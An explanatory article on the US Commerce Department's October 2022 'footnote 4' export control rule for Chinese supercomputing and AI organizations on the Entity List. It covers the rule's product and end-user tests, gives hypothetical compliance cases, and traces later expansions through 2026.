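# The Footnote 4 Rule for Chinese Supercomputer Entities on the US Entity List

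## The Entity List and the 28 organizations designated in October 2022

The footnote 4 rule is a United States export control that restricts what companies anywhere in the world may sell to certain Chinese organizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in October 2022. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of commercial goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The rule initially applied to 28 organizations in China, including the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and seven national supercomputing centers.

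All 28 were already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organizations that may not receive American goods without a license. In October 2022, BIS added Footnote 4 to their entries, extending the license requirement to many goods made outside the United States with American technology or with equipment derived from it. A Taiwanese factory that uses such equipment to make processors may therefore need a BIS license to supply Sugon, even if the processors contain no American parts and never enter the United States.

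### What a listing does

BIS publishes the Entity List as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it administers. The list began as a public warning about organizations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the grounds for listing later expanded to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organization has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS can put a listing into effect without first proposing it and taking public comments. It reasoned in 2015 that an organization with advance notice could rush its purchases or set up new names and addresses to trade under.

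The End-User Review Committee decides on changes to the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry, so a single department can keep an organization on the list against the wishes of the rest. Footnote 4 changed 28 existing entries and therefore required a unanimous vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) recorded in its notice of the new rule that the agencies on the committee had approved the changes.

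Each Entity List entry gives the organization's names, aliases and addresses, the goods for which a supplier needs a license, and the policy under which BIS reviews applications. For all 28 organizations, the license requirement covers "all items subject to the EAR", including ordinary goods that an American supplier could sell to another Chinese customer without a license. The requirement applies whether the organization is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the end user. BIS reviews most of these applications under a presumption of denial, so it refuses them unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve.

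### Why listing left a gap

The license requirement applies only to items "subject to the EAR", which include US-origin goods anywhere in the world. A dealer in Singapore who resells an American server to a listed organization therefore needs a license, just as a dealer in Texas does. According to an analysis on JD Supra of the October 2019 listings, the place of the transaction makes no difference.

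Goods made in other countries are harder to control. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item bound for China comes under US control when controlled US-origin content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. Content counts as "controlled" if it would need a license to be sent to the destination country on its own. If a Malaysian company builds a $10,000 server with $2,000 worth of controlled American components, their share is 20 percent, and under this rule the company can sell the server to a listed Chinese laboratory without a license. With $3,000 worth, the share is 30 percent, and the company needs a license.

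This calculation works badly for chips. The American contribution to a processor made in Taiwan or South Korea is often the software used to design it and the machines used to etch and test it. Neither is part of the finished chip, so its American content can be zero.

A foreign direct product rule is a way of counting that contribution. It brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because of the technology, software or equipment that went into producing it, whatever the item contains. The oldest of these rules was narrow, as BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) shows. It applied only if all of the following held:

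- the item came from US-origin technology or software sensitive enough that BIS asked recipients for written assurances, or from a plant or essential equipment that was itself a product of such technology;
- the item was itself subject to national security controls;
- the item was bound for one of a specified group of countries, China among them.

BIS had also written similar rules for spacecraft and military items. None of these rules covered ordinary commercial processors that were not sensitive enough for national security controls, so a listed organization could buy them from a foreign plant much as any other customer could.

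### The Huawei precedent

BIS broke with this pattern in 2020 over the telecommunications company Huawei. On May 15, it announced tighter controls aimed at the company and its affiliates outside the United States (Simpson Thacher, 2020). It amended the controls in August.

BIS attached "footnote 1" to some Entity List entries and wrote a foreign direct product rule that applied only to those organizations. The rule depended on the customer and no longer on the country of destination, and it could cover items that were not sensitive in themselves. An item qualified if it was the direct product of technology or software under any of sixteen control codes for electronics, computers and telecommunications, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment was such a product. The supplier also had to know that a footnote 1 organization was a party to the deal, or that the item would go into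 something such an organization made or bought. BIS had explained in August 2020 that "essential" equipment meant any equipment involved in any stage of production, including testing.

Under that definition, the rule could cover a chip plant outside the United States because of one tester built from American technology, even if the plant bought most of its machines from Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

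In February 2022 BIS gathered all its foreign direct product rules into one section of the regulations, § 734.9. It also spelled out that a foreign-made item subject to the EAR does not need a license unless a separate provision requires one. The October 2022 footnote 4 rule therefore both widened the set of foreign-made goods subject to the EAR for the 28 organizations, using its own product test, and required a license for those goods. BIS left the footnote 1 rule unchanged.

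### The 28 organizations

BIS first added the 28 organizations to the Entity List between May 2001 and August 2022, according to the entries in its October 2022 rule. The rule's preamble gives the range, not quite accurately, as 2015 to 2021.

| Original listing | Organizations that received footnote 4 in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | Northwestern Polytechnical University |
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; National Supercomputing Centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin |
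| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit; Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology |
| October 2019 | SenseTime; Megvii; Yitu; Dahua; iFlytek |
| June 2020 | Harbin Institute of Technology; Intellifusion |
| December 2020 | Beijing Institute of Technology |
| April 2021 | National Supercomputing Centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; Sunway Microelectronics; Tianjin Phytium Information Technology |
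| November 2021 | New H3C Semiconductor Technologies |
| December 2021 | Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics |
| August 2022 | 772 Research Institute of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation |

Sixteen of these organizations are part of China's supercomputing effort, and the first of them were listed over suspected nuclear weapons work. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which were housed at the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The committee listed the university and the three centers in February 2015 because the US government believed that the machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities". BIS decided to review license applications for these four case by case, a milder policy than the presumption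 of denial it set for the other seven parties in the same notice. By October 2022, the presumption of denial applied to all four as well.

The university continued to procure goods after it was listed. By June 2019, BIS had found it using the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University" and four unlisted addresses to do so, and had added the alias and addresses to the university's entry.

The same notice, BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), named three leaders of China's work on exascale computing, meaning machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second. They were the defense university; Sugon, which had publicly acknowledged military users of its computers; and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute, which belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff. BIS added the other three organizations in the June 2019 group because it found that their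 ownership ties to Sugon created a significant risk of military work, though it did not accuse them of doing such work themselves. Sugon held a majority of Higon, which Bloomberg News' *U.S. adds Chinese technology companies to export blacklist* (2019) identified as the Chinese affiliate of the American chipmaker AMD. Higon held a majority of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, a designer of server chips on the x86 architecture, and a substantial share of Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics.

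BIS published less detailed grounds for the seven organizations it added in April 2021. It stated in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) that they had procured US-origin items and that their activities supported China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs. It did not specify which of these applied to each organization, such as Phytium or the Wuxi center. The group added four more national supercomputing centers and three chip developers to the list.

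"Supercomputer entities" is a poor description of the other twelve. Half of them sell artificial intelligence or surveillance products, and BIS had already listed that half over human rights. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS named organizations implicated in mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. That batch is easily confused with the footnote 4 group because it also had 28 members, made up of 20 government bodies and eight private companies according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Five of the eight companies received footnote 4 three years later: the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the camera maker Dahua, and the speech recognition company iFlytek. Hikvision, Dahua's larger rival, was also in the 2019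 batch but did not receive footnote 4, and BIS did not explain why.

Intellifusion, the sixth of these companies, was added in June 2020 on similar grounds, as set out in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020). Neither notice alleges anything about weapons. The entries still reflect this difference in origin, because BIS kept case-by-case review for five of the six companies when suppliers apply to send them certain protective and detection equipment and goods needed against infectious disease. Dahua had a similar exception in 2019, but its October 2022 entry has a presumption of denial with no exception.

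Three of the remaining six are universities. Harbin Institute of Technology had sought US technology for Chinese missile programs, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). The October 2022 rule gives only the dates and citations of the earlier notices for Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beijing Institute of Technology, not the grounds for listing them. It also omits the grounds for New H3C Semiconductor, for Changsha Jingjia, a designer of graphics processors, and for the 772 Institute, an aerospace body also known as Beijing Microelectronics Technology Institute. The 772 Institute had been on the list for less than two months when BIS released the footnote 4 rule.

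### BIS's reason for the footnote, and its dates

BIS justified the footnote in one sentence of the October 2022 rule. It wrote that many supercomputer parts and components based on US technology and software "are not produced in the United States", and that more conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution to these organizations' advanced computing. BIS's wider concern was that, in its view, China was using supercomputers and advanced chips to improve calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other weapons, and to speed up military planning and decisions.

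This reasoning fits the sixteen supercomputing organizations closely. A national center that could not buy an American processor could still order a foreign one made with American tools, and the original listings did not prevent this. The reasoning fits SenseTime or iFlytek less well, since neither is a supercomputing center or a weapons laboratory. The closest BIS came to giving a reason for including them was elsewhere in the preamble, where it objected to AI surveillance tools that depend on processing huge amounts of data. BIS also wrote that computing facilities "located at these entities" were used in designing stealth technology, space planes and nuclear weapons, but it did not identify the facilities or their owners. It gave no criterion for applying the footnote to these 28 out of all the Chinese organizations on the Entity List.

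Footnote 4 was part of a larger package of controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the package on October 7, 2022, and the *Federal Register* published it on October 13. According to a BIS (2022) press release, the package took effect in phases. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment applied from October 7, limits on American citizens and companies supporting certain Chinese chip plants from October 12, and the advanced computing and supercomputer controls, including footnote 4, from October 21. The public could comment until December 12.

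Foreign suppliers therefore had 14 days' warning before footnote 4 applied to their sales. BIS had given the same notice in 2020 when, as Simpson Thacher noted, it announced on May 22 that 33 listings would take effect on June 5. Those listings included Harbin Institute of Technology and Intellifusion. Two weeks is long enough for some of the hurried purchases that BIS had warned about in 2015.

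## How the rule decides whether a foreign-made item needs a license

From October 21, 2022, any company outside the United States that supplied one of the 28 organizations, directly or through others, had to check its goods against two sections of the EAR. Section 734.9(e)(2) determines whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. It has a product test, which concerns how the item was made, and an end-user test, which concerns who is involved in the sale and what the item will go into. The rule covers an item only if it passes both tests. Section 744.11(a)(2)(ii) then sets the license requirement, and the organization's entry on the Entity List sets the policy for reviewing license applications.

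### The product test

An item can pass the product test by either of two routes. Under the direct-product route, the item must be the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 18 Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), the codes that identify types of item on the US control list. Under the plant route, the item must come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of US-origin technology or software under the same 18 codes. The plant or component can come from any country, so a Japanese machine built from American technology counts.

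The first digit of an ECCN gives the category and the letter gives the kind of item. All 18 codes in the BIS rule have the letter D, for software, or E, for technology, which includes designs and manufacturing know-how.

| Category | Software | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 3: Electronics | 3D001, 3D991 | 3E001, 3E002, 3E003, 3E991 |
| 4: Computers | 4D001, 4D993, 4D994 | 4E001, 4E992, 4E993 |
| 5: Telecommunications and information security | 5D001, 5D002, 5D991 | 5E001, 5E002, 5E991 |

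Some of these codes, such as 3E991 and 4E992, include technology for less advanced chips and computers. BIS controls this technology only for anti-terrorism reasons. That control on its own requires a license for Iran, Syria or North Korea, but not for China. A foreign-made item can therefore meet the product test because of American technology that most Chinese companies could receive without a license.

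A "direct product" is the immediate result of using the technology or software, which limits the direct-product route. BIS gave an example in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of answers about the footnote 1 rule for Huawei, which uses the same concepts. If a cellphone maker uses American software only to engineer a phone, the direct product is usually the design, not the phone. But BIS also treated chips designed in the United States and manufactured abroad as direct products of US technology. The two answers are consistent because the software produces a design, and the design is itself technology that a factory uses to make the chip.

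The plant route has no such limit, because it depends on the equipment, not on where the design came from. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* treats a major component of a plant as the same "essential" equipment as in the Huawei rule, including testers. When companies asked for a list of essential machines, BIS declined and left producers to assess their own. It confirmed that US-origin testers under ECCNs 3B991 and 3B992 count as essential. Neither code is in the table above, but these testers are the direct product of software under 3D991 or technology under 3E991, which are both in the table.

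Neither route sets a minimum performance for the item, so a cheap microcontroller meets the criteria as easily as a leading processor if both went through the same tester. BIS's later summary, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists the foreign product under footnote 4 as "any item". BIS had already explained that the footnote 1 rule was not confined to semiconductors, and that suppliers of cameras, screens and earphones also had to check their products. Even "EAR99" goods, the residual class with no specific code on the control list, can meet the criteria if equipment specified in the rule helped to make them.

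### The end-user test

The end-user test also has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The party condition applies when a footnote 4 entity is a party to a transaction involving the item, for example as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. An intermediate consignee can be a freight forwarder, so a footnote 4 entity can trigger the rule without using the goods.

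The supply-chain limb applies when the item will go into a part, component or piece of equipment that a footnote 4 entity produces, purchases or orders. It also applies when someone will use the item to produce or develop one. A measuring instrument sold to a contractor could fall under this limb if the contractor will use it to develop a circuit board that Sugon has ordered. The limb can apply even if the instrument does not become part of the board and Sugon takes no part in the sale.

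Both limbs require "knowledge", which in the EAR means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability. The rule can therefore treat two identical memory chips from the same production line differently. A chip is subject to the EAR under this rule if the supplier knows it is going into a Sugon server, but not if the supplier lacks that knowledge.

### The license requirement, exceptions and review

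The wording of § 744.11(a)(2)(ii) differs slightly from that of the end-user test. The section requires a license when a footnote 4 entity is a party to the transaction, which repeats the test's party limb. It also requires a license for an item that will be used in the "development" or "production" of a part, component or equipment that such an entity produces, purchases or orders, but it omits the words "incorporated into", which appear in the end-user test.

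Both limbs therefore carry a license requirement, with a possible but probably small gap for some incorporated items. "Production" in the EAR covers every production stage, so a company that builds a memory module into a new server is using the module to produce the server. The missing words could matter if someone adds a part to finished equipment, but the footnote 4 entity that owns the equipment will often be the end user of the part, and so a party to the transaction.

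BIS's summaries of this requirement were narrower than the regulation. The preamble to the October 2022 rule mentions only transactions in which a footnote 4 entity is a party. Kendler (2022), the BIS official responsible for export administration, likewise spoke of exports "to any of the 28 entities" in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. The regulation also includes the supply-chain provision, so a component maker that relied on either summary could have missed its own obligation.

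Footnote 1 had the opposite problem, because its license provision named only the party limb, yet BIS told companies they needed a license under both limbs. BIS later removed the mismatch from both footnotes. By December 2024, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* required a license for any foreign-made item subject to the EAR under the footnote 1 or footnote 4 rule, whoever received it.

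Suppliers to footnote 4 entities cannot avoid the requirement by using a license exception, a standing permission to ship certain goods without applying. Section 744.11 bars exceptions unless the organization's own entry allows them, and none of the 28 entries did. Under the footnote 1 rule, by contrast, a supplier can use any exception whose conditions it meets. In October 2022, BIS issued a temporary general license to keep some electronics supply chains in China running until April 2023, but it did not override the Entity List.

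BIS reviews license applications under the policy stated in each organization's entry, which is a presumption of denial for nearly all goods. Kendler said that when applying this presumption, BIS would consider the risk of diversion to military users and whether similar goods were available from foreign sources. Footnote 4 does not include the case-by-case review that BIS allows under footnote 1 for items that can support only telecommunications below the 5G level.

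### How it differs from the neighboring rules

BIS created two more foreign direct product rules in the same October 2022 package. The table compares them with the two Entity List rules, as they stood then.

| Rule | ECCNs for the technology or software | Foreign-made items covered | What the supplier must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 | 16 | Any | A footnote 1 entity is a party, or the item will go into or help to make something it produces, purchases or orders |
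| Footnote 4 | 18 | Any | The same, for a footnote 4 entity |
| Advanced computing | 19 | Chips and computers above set performance levels, and related technology | The item is going to China, alone or inside certain other goods, or is chipmaking technology from a company based in China |
| Supercomputer | 18, or 17 under the plant route | Any | The item is for a supercomputer in China, or for parts or equipment that will be used in one |

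JD Supra calls footnotes 1 and 4 "very similar". Their product tests differ in that footnote 4 adds 5D002 and 5E002, the codes for encryption software and technology. A network security device made directly with American encryption technology could therefore meet the footnote 4 test even if its maker used nothing under the other 16 codes. The addition probably changes little for most chips, because the equipment that makes and tests them already falls under the electronics codes.

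The advanced computing rule depends on the chip and its destination. It can apply to any customer in China, listed or not, but only if the chip is above a performance threshold. Kendler put the threshold at 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, combined with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. An ordinary desktop processor falls below it, so a foreign supplier could send one to an unlisted Chinese company without a license under this rule. The same processor could need a license under footnote 4 if the buyer were Phytium.

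The supercomputer rule depends on whether the machine meets BIS's definition of a supercomputer. The definition covers systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and double-precision calculations use 64-bit numbers. The volume equals that of about 400 racks, each 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. Kendler described such machines as "exascale", but the threshold is a tenth of exascale performance.

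Neither the supercomputer rule nor footnote 4 sets a minimum performance for individual parts. But the license requirement related to the supercomputer rule, in § 744.23, is narrower than footnote 4's. For supercomputers, it covers only chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components under listed codes, so an EAR99 cooling pump would not need a license under § 744.23. The pump would need one under footnote 4 if it passed the footnote 4 product test and the buyer were the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi.

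A foreign-made processor for a large new machine at the Wuxi center could fall under both the footnote 4 rule and the supercomputer rule. In that case, BIS applies the review policy in the center's Entity List entry. If SenseTime buys a low-end chip for a camera, only the footnote 4 rule is likely to apply.

### Three hypothetical cases

#### A Phytium processor made in Taiwan

Suppose a Taiwanese foundry, a factory that makes chips to its customers' designs, produces an ordinary server processor for Phytium. The processor contains no American parts and is not subject to national security controls. But the foundry's etching and testing machines are direct products of US-origin technology classified under 3E001 and 3E991.

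Before October 21, 2022, the foundry did not need a license because the processor was not subject to the EAR. Phytium's April 2021 listing allowed no license exceptions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds Chinese Supercomputing Centers and Companies to Entity List* (2021), but it did not affect the processor. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the listing would not stop Phytium from buying from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021).

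A week after the listing, *US-China tech war* (Feng and Pan, 2021) cited an unnamed source who said that TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium. If that is right, the footnote imposed a legal barrier on trade that TSMC had already cut back by choice.

From October 21, 2022, the foundry needs a license, and it would need one even if the processor were slower. The processor meets the product test through the plant route because of the etching and testing machines, and it meets the end-user test because Phytium is the purchaser. No license exception is available, and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

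The foundry may need a license before the processor is finished. Under footnote 1, BIS requires a license when a foundry exports a wafer (the silicon disc that holds the unfinished chips) to another manufacturer and knows that a listed organization is a party to the sale of the finished chip. The footnote 1 rule has a note confirming that it covers wafers. Footnote 4 has no such note, but it covers any "foreign-produced item" and makes no exception for wafers.

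#### Memory for a server that Sugon ordered

In the second case, Sugon orders servers from a manufacturer in Malaysia, which buys ordinary memory modules from a South Korean supplier. Sugon has no part in the memory sale.

The modules will almost certainly meet the product test. In a later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) stated that one can presume that at least one qualifying American tool was used to produce any integrated circuit. The bureau was writing about a different footnote, but it based the presumption on how common such tools are in chip factories, and that reason applies here too.

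The South Korean supplier needs a license to ship the modules to Malaysia if it knows they are for Sugon's servers, or is aware of a high probability that they are, because they then meet the supply-chain condition. Otherwise, footnote 4 does not apply to its sale.

If the supplier instead knows that 2,000 of the 10,000 modules are for Sugon, BIS's answers on footnote 1 imply that it needs a license for those 2,000. If it knows that some are for Sugon but not how many, it should ask the manufacturer. If the manufacturer does not say, the supplier needs a license for all 10,000.

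The Malaysian manufacturer has to check the finished servers separately, because containing memory that is subject to the EAR does not by itself make the servers subject to it. But if the manufacturer tests the servers on essential equipment that meets the plant route, the servers themselves pass the product test, and Sugon's role as purchaser meets the end-user condition.

#### A pump made without covered technology or equipment

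In the third case, a German company sells a cooling pump to the Wuxi center. The company made the pump without technology or software under the 18 codes, and without essential equipment derived from US-origin technology or software under those codes. The pump does not meet the product test, so footnote 4 does not require a license, even though the company knows who the customer is. The company still has to check the pump's American content under the de minimis rule.

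An American lathe in the factory would not necessarily change this, because machine tools and their technology belong to Category 2 of the control list and all 18 codes are in Categories 3, 4 and 5. An American electronics tester could change it if the company needs it to produce the pump's control board.

The pump does not become subject to the EAR just because it contains a purchased control chip, but the chip itself may be subject if its maker used American tools. If it is, under BIS's answers on footnote 1, the pump company would have to confirm that the chip supplier had a license for this use, or get one itself, before selling the pump to Wuxi.

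## How the rule has grown since 2022

By December 2026, footnote 4 covered many more companies than the original 28 organizations, and its product test for foreign goods included more kinds of American technology. In September 2025, BIS extended the footnote to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, but it suspended that change six weeks later. BIS wrote separate rules to address two other gaps, in chipmaking equipment and rented computing power.

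### More companies

The first 28 organizations were already on the Entity List when BIS gave them footnote 4. In later rounds, BIS added companies to the list and gave them the footnote at the same time.

| Date | Organizations that received footnote 4 | Main reasons BIS gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 21 organizations working on AI chips, including Cambricon | Acquiring US-origin goods for China's military modernization; close ties to government organizations |
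| October 2023 | 13: the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries | Developing advanced computing chips |
| January 2025 | Sophgo, a chip designer, and related companies | Developing advanced chips that help China build weapons and surveillance systems; risk of diversion to Huawei |
| September 2025 | Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics; Sino IC Technology | Acquiring US-origin goods for military modernization; supplying China's military and security services |

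The December 2022 group was part of a larger batch. BIS listed 36 organizations in China and Japan that month, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory, according to *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

These rounds shifted the footnote toward companies that design chips. A supercomputing center under footnote 4 mainly loses access to other companies' products, but a chip designer without a factory also loses the means of making its own. In October 2023, BIS specified that foundries producing chips for the 13 listed companies need a license before sending the chips to them or to anyone acting for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Taiwanese foundry with an order from Phytium is in the same position.

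In the January 2025 round, the Bureau of Industry and Security also objected that the companies supplied Chinese public security bodies and might divert goods to Huawei. Footnote 1 already covered Huawei, but if another company hides its connection to Huawei when placing an order, the foundry may lack the knowledge that footnote 1 requires. If footnote 4 applies to that company, the foundry needs a license whether or not it suspects Huawei's involvement.

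To tell whether an entry carries footnote 4, a supplier has to look for the footnote in the entry's license requirement column. A computing-related reason for the listing is not enough. In September 2025, BIS listed Shanghai Fudan's Hong Kong affiliate alongside the mainland company and for the same reasons, but the sentence assigning footnote 4 in the Federal Register names only the mainland company and Sino IC. The usual wording of the license requirement is not enough either, because BIS uses the phrase "for all items subject to the EAR" with and without the footnote. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes that phrase from the entries for the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia, which BIS listed in November 2026 over the risk that they would divert advanced chips.

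In March 2025, BIS added 82 organizations to the Entity List, 53 of them in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities*. One aim was to limit China's ability to acquire and develop exascale computers for military use, which is close to the original purpose of footnote 4. The additions included subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, as well as the server companies Nettrix and Suma. Their business makes them likely candidates for the footnote, but the aim of the listing does not establish whether BIS applied it to them.

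BIS made 28 designations originally, 21 in December 2022, 13 in October 2023 and two in September 2025, for a total of 64. The January 2025 group adds to that total. The number in force may differ because BIS can remove or revise entries.

### More technology

The original product test listed 18 ECCNs for software and technology, and by December 2024 it listed 26. All eight additions are in Category 3, electronics, and most concern equipment for making chips.

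| Software | Technology | Equipment they relate to |
|---|---|---|
| 3D901 | 3E901 | 3B903, certain scanning electron microscopes, among other items |
| 3D992 | 3E992 | The most tightly controlled chipmaking equipment in 3B001 and 3B002 |
| 3D993 | 3E993 | 3B993, other chipmaking equipment, including some lithography machines |
| 3D994 | 3E994 | 3B994, a further group of chipmaking equipment |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the longer list into the EAR through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but suppliers had until December 31 to comply with this part. BIS also added the same eight codes to the footnote 1 list, which grew from 16 codes to 24.

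The increase from 18 to 26 codes overstates the change, because the rule that added the eight codes also reorganized the control list. BIS created six of the eight in that reorganization and moved some existing controls into them. For example, it moved a control on certain lithography equipment from 3B001 to 3B993. The control on the technology for making that equipment presumably moved too, from 3E001, which was already on the footnote 4 list, to 3E993. If BIS had left the footnote 4 list unchanged, the footnote 4 rule would have lost some of its coverage.

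Most chips, including the Phytium processor in the earlier example, already met the test. The new codes matter only for a plant whose sole link to covered American technology is through one of them.

### Companies owned by listed organizations

Until September 2025, a listing generally covered only the listed company, including any branch in the same country that was not legally separate. It did not cover legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too, so BIS had to list Sugon's subsidiaries by name in 2019. BIS worried that listed companies could set up new firms faster than it could list them.

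The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on September 29, 2025. It automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed organizations together hold at least 50 percent. Indirect ownership counts, so if listed organizations hold half of one company and that company holds half of another, the restrictions apply to both.

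If the owners face different restrictions, the company is subject to the strictest. The same is true of footnotes, so Footnote 4 applies to the company if any listed owner has it, even one with a minority share.

Suppose Sugon owns 30 percent of a server maker in Vietnam, and a Chinese company that is on the Entity List without a footnote 4 designation owns 25 percent. Together they own 55 percent, so under the Affiliates Rule a South Korean supplier would treat the server maker as a footnote 4 entity. If the supplier's memory chips met the product test, the supplier would need a license to sell them to the server maker, even if none were for Sugon.

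Different shares can change the result:

| Owned by Sugon | Owned by a listed company without footnote 4 | Total | Result for the server maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 55% | Footnote 4 applies |
| 10% | 45% | 55% | Footnote 4 applies |
| 30% | 15% | 45% | No automatic restriction, but the supplier should investigate the risk of diversion |
| 0% | 55% | 55% | Ordinary Entity List restrictions apply, but not footnote 4 |

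The rule also made suppliers responsible for finding out who owns their customers. If a supplier knows that a listed organization owns part of a company but cannot determine how much, it must find out, obtain a license or find an applicable license exception before going ahead. Searching the government's published lists by name is no longer enough, because those lists do not include every company the rule covers.

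BIS expected only about 170 extra license applications a year from the change to the Entity List and five from the change to the foreign direct product rules. These figures leave out much of the likely effect. A supplier that investigates a customer and finds no listed owner does not apply for a license, and neither does one that drops the sale because an application would face a presumption of denial.

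The rule operated for only six weeks. After President Trump and President Xi reached a trade truce in late October 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end date to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension, but it coincided with a two-month extension of China's suspension of its own export controls on 16 US entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked China's extension to the latest round of trade talks.

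During the suspension, the older standard applies. The South Korean supplier does not need a footnote 4 license to sell memory to the Vietnamese server maker, as long as the server maker is not itself listed and no footnote 4 entity is otherwise involved. The supply-chain condition still applies to memory for servers that Sugon has ordered, whoever owns the server maker.

Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return when the suspension ends, though possibly in a different form. In 2025 BIS asked whether the ownership threshold should be lower than 50 percent, and in November 2026 it said it would consider the public comments in future rules.

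### Footnote 5 and chipmaking equipment

In December 2024, BIS created footnote 5 for listed organizations that it believed were helping, or could help, China produce advanced chips. A chipmaker might never appear in a footnote 4 transaction, even if its chips could later be used in a supercomputer. Footnote 5 lets BIS restrict the foreign machines such a company uses.

Footnote 5 applies only to specified chipmaking equipment and related parts and accessories, while footnote 4 can apply to any item, including an ordinary cable or pump. But for the goods it covers, footnote 5 has an additional way to bring foreign items under US control, based on what a machine contains.

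This route matters when a machine is not itself a product of covered American technology or equipment. Suppose a Malaysian company uses no American technology or tools to build a machine that is on the footnote 5 equipment list, but installs a control chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with an American tester. The chip would bring the whole machine under US control through footnote 5, but not through footnote 4, as in the example of the German pump and its control chip.

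BIS presumes that chip factories use qualifying American tools, so a supplier whose machine contains any chip must investigate before selling it to a footnote 5 company. BIS also removed the 25 percent de minimis threshold for this equipment when it contains certain US-origin chips. Even one inexpensive American chip can therefore make a machine subject to US export rules.

Footnote 5 has country exemptions, which footnote 4 lacks. BIS exempted most sales from a group of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments belong to multilateral export control groups and can restrict the equipment themselves. The exemption depends both on where the machine is shipped from and on where the exporter has its headquarters:

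- A Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands to a footnote 5 company in China generally does not need a license under this rule.
- If the Dutch company ships from Malaysia, it needs a license only for equipment under 3B993.
- A Malaysian company shipping from Malaysia needs a license for nearly all of the equipment that footnote 5 covers.
- A company with a Chinese parent needs a license for 3B993 equipment even if it ships from the Netherlands.

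None of these exemptions covers a supplier to a footnote 4 entity. If the Dutch company sells Sugon a machine that meets the footnote 4 product test, the company needs a license wherever the machine ships from. BIS is also more open to approving sales under footnote 5. Unless an entry specifies otherwise, BIS reviews an application case by case when a foreign-made machine that needs no license can do the same job.

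BIS issued a companion rule for the most tightly controlled equipment. The rule covers shipments to China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List.

### Remote access to advanced chips

Footnote 4 restricts goods based on who buys or uses them, which makes it poorly suited to cloud computing. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys advanced processors for its own use and later rents computing time on them to Sugon. Sugon does not receive the processors, and they do not go into anything that Sugon makes or has ordered. That arrangement is hard to fit into the footnote 4 end-user test, especially if the data center had no plans to serve Sugon when it bought the processors.

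The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Chinese customer does not have to be on the Entity List.

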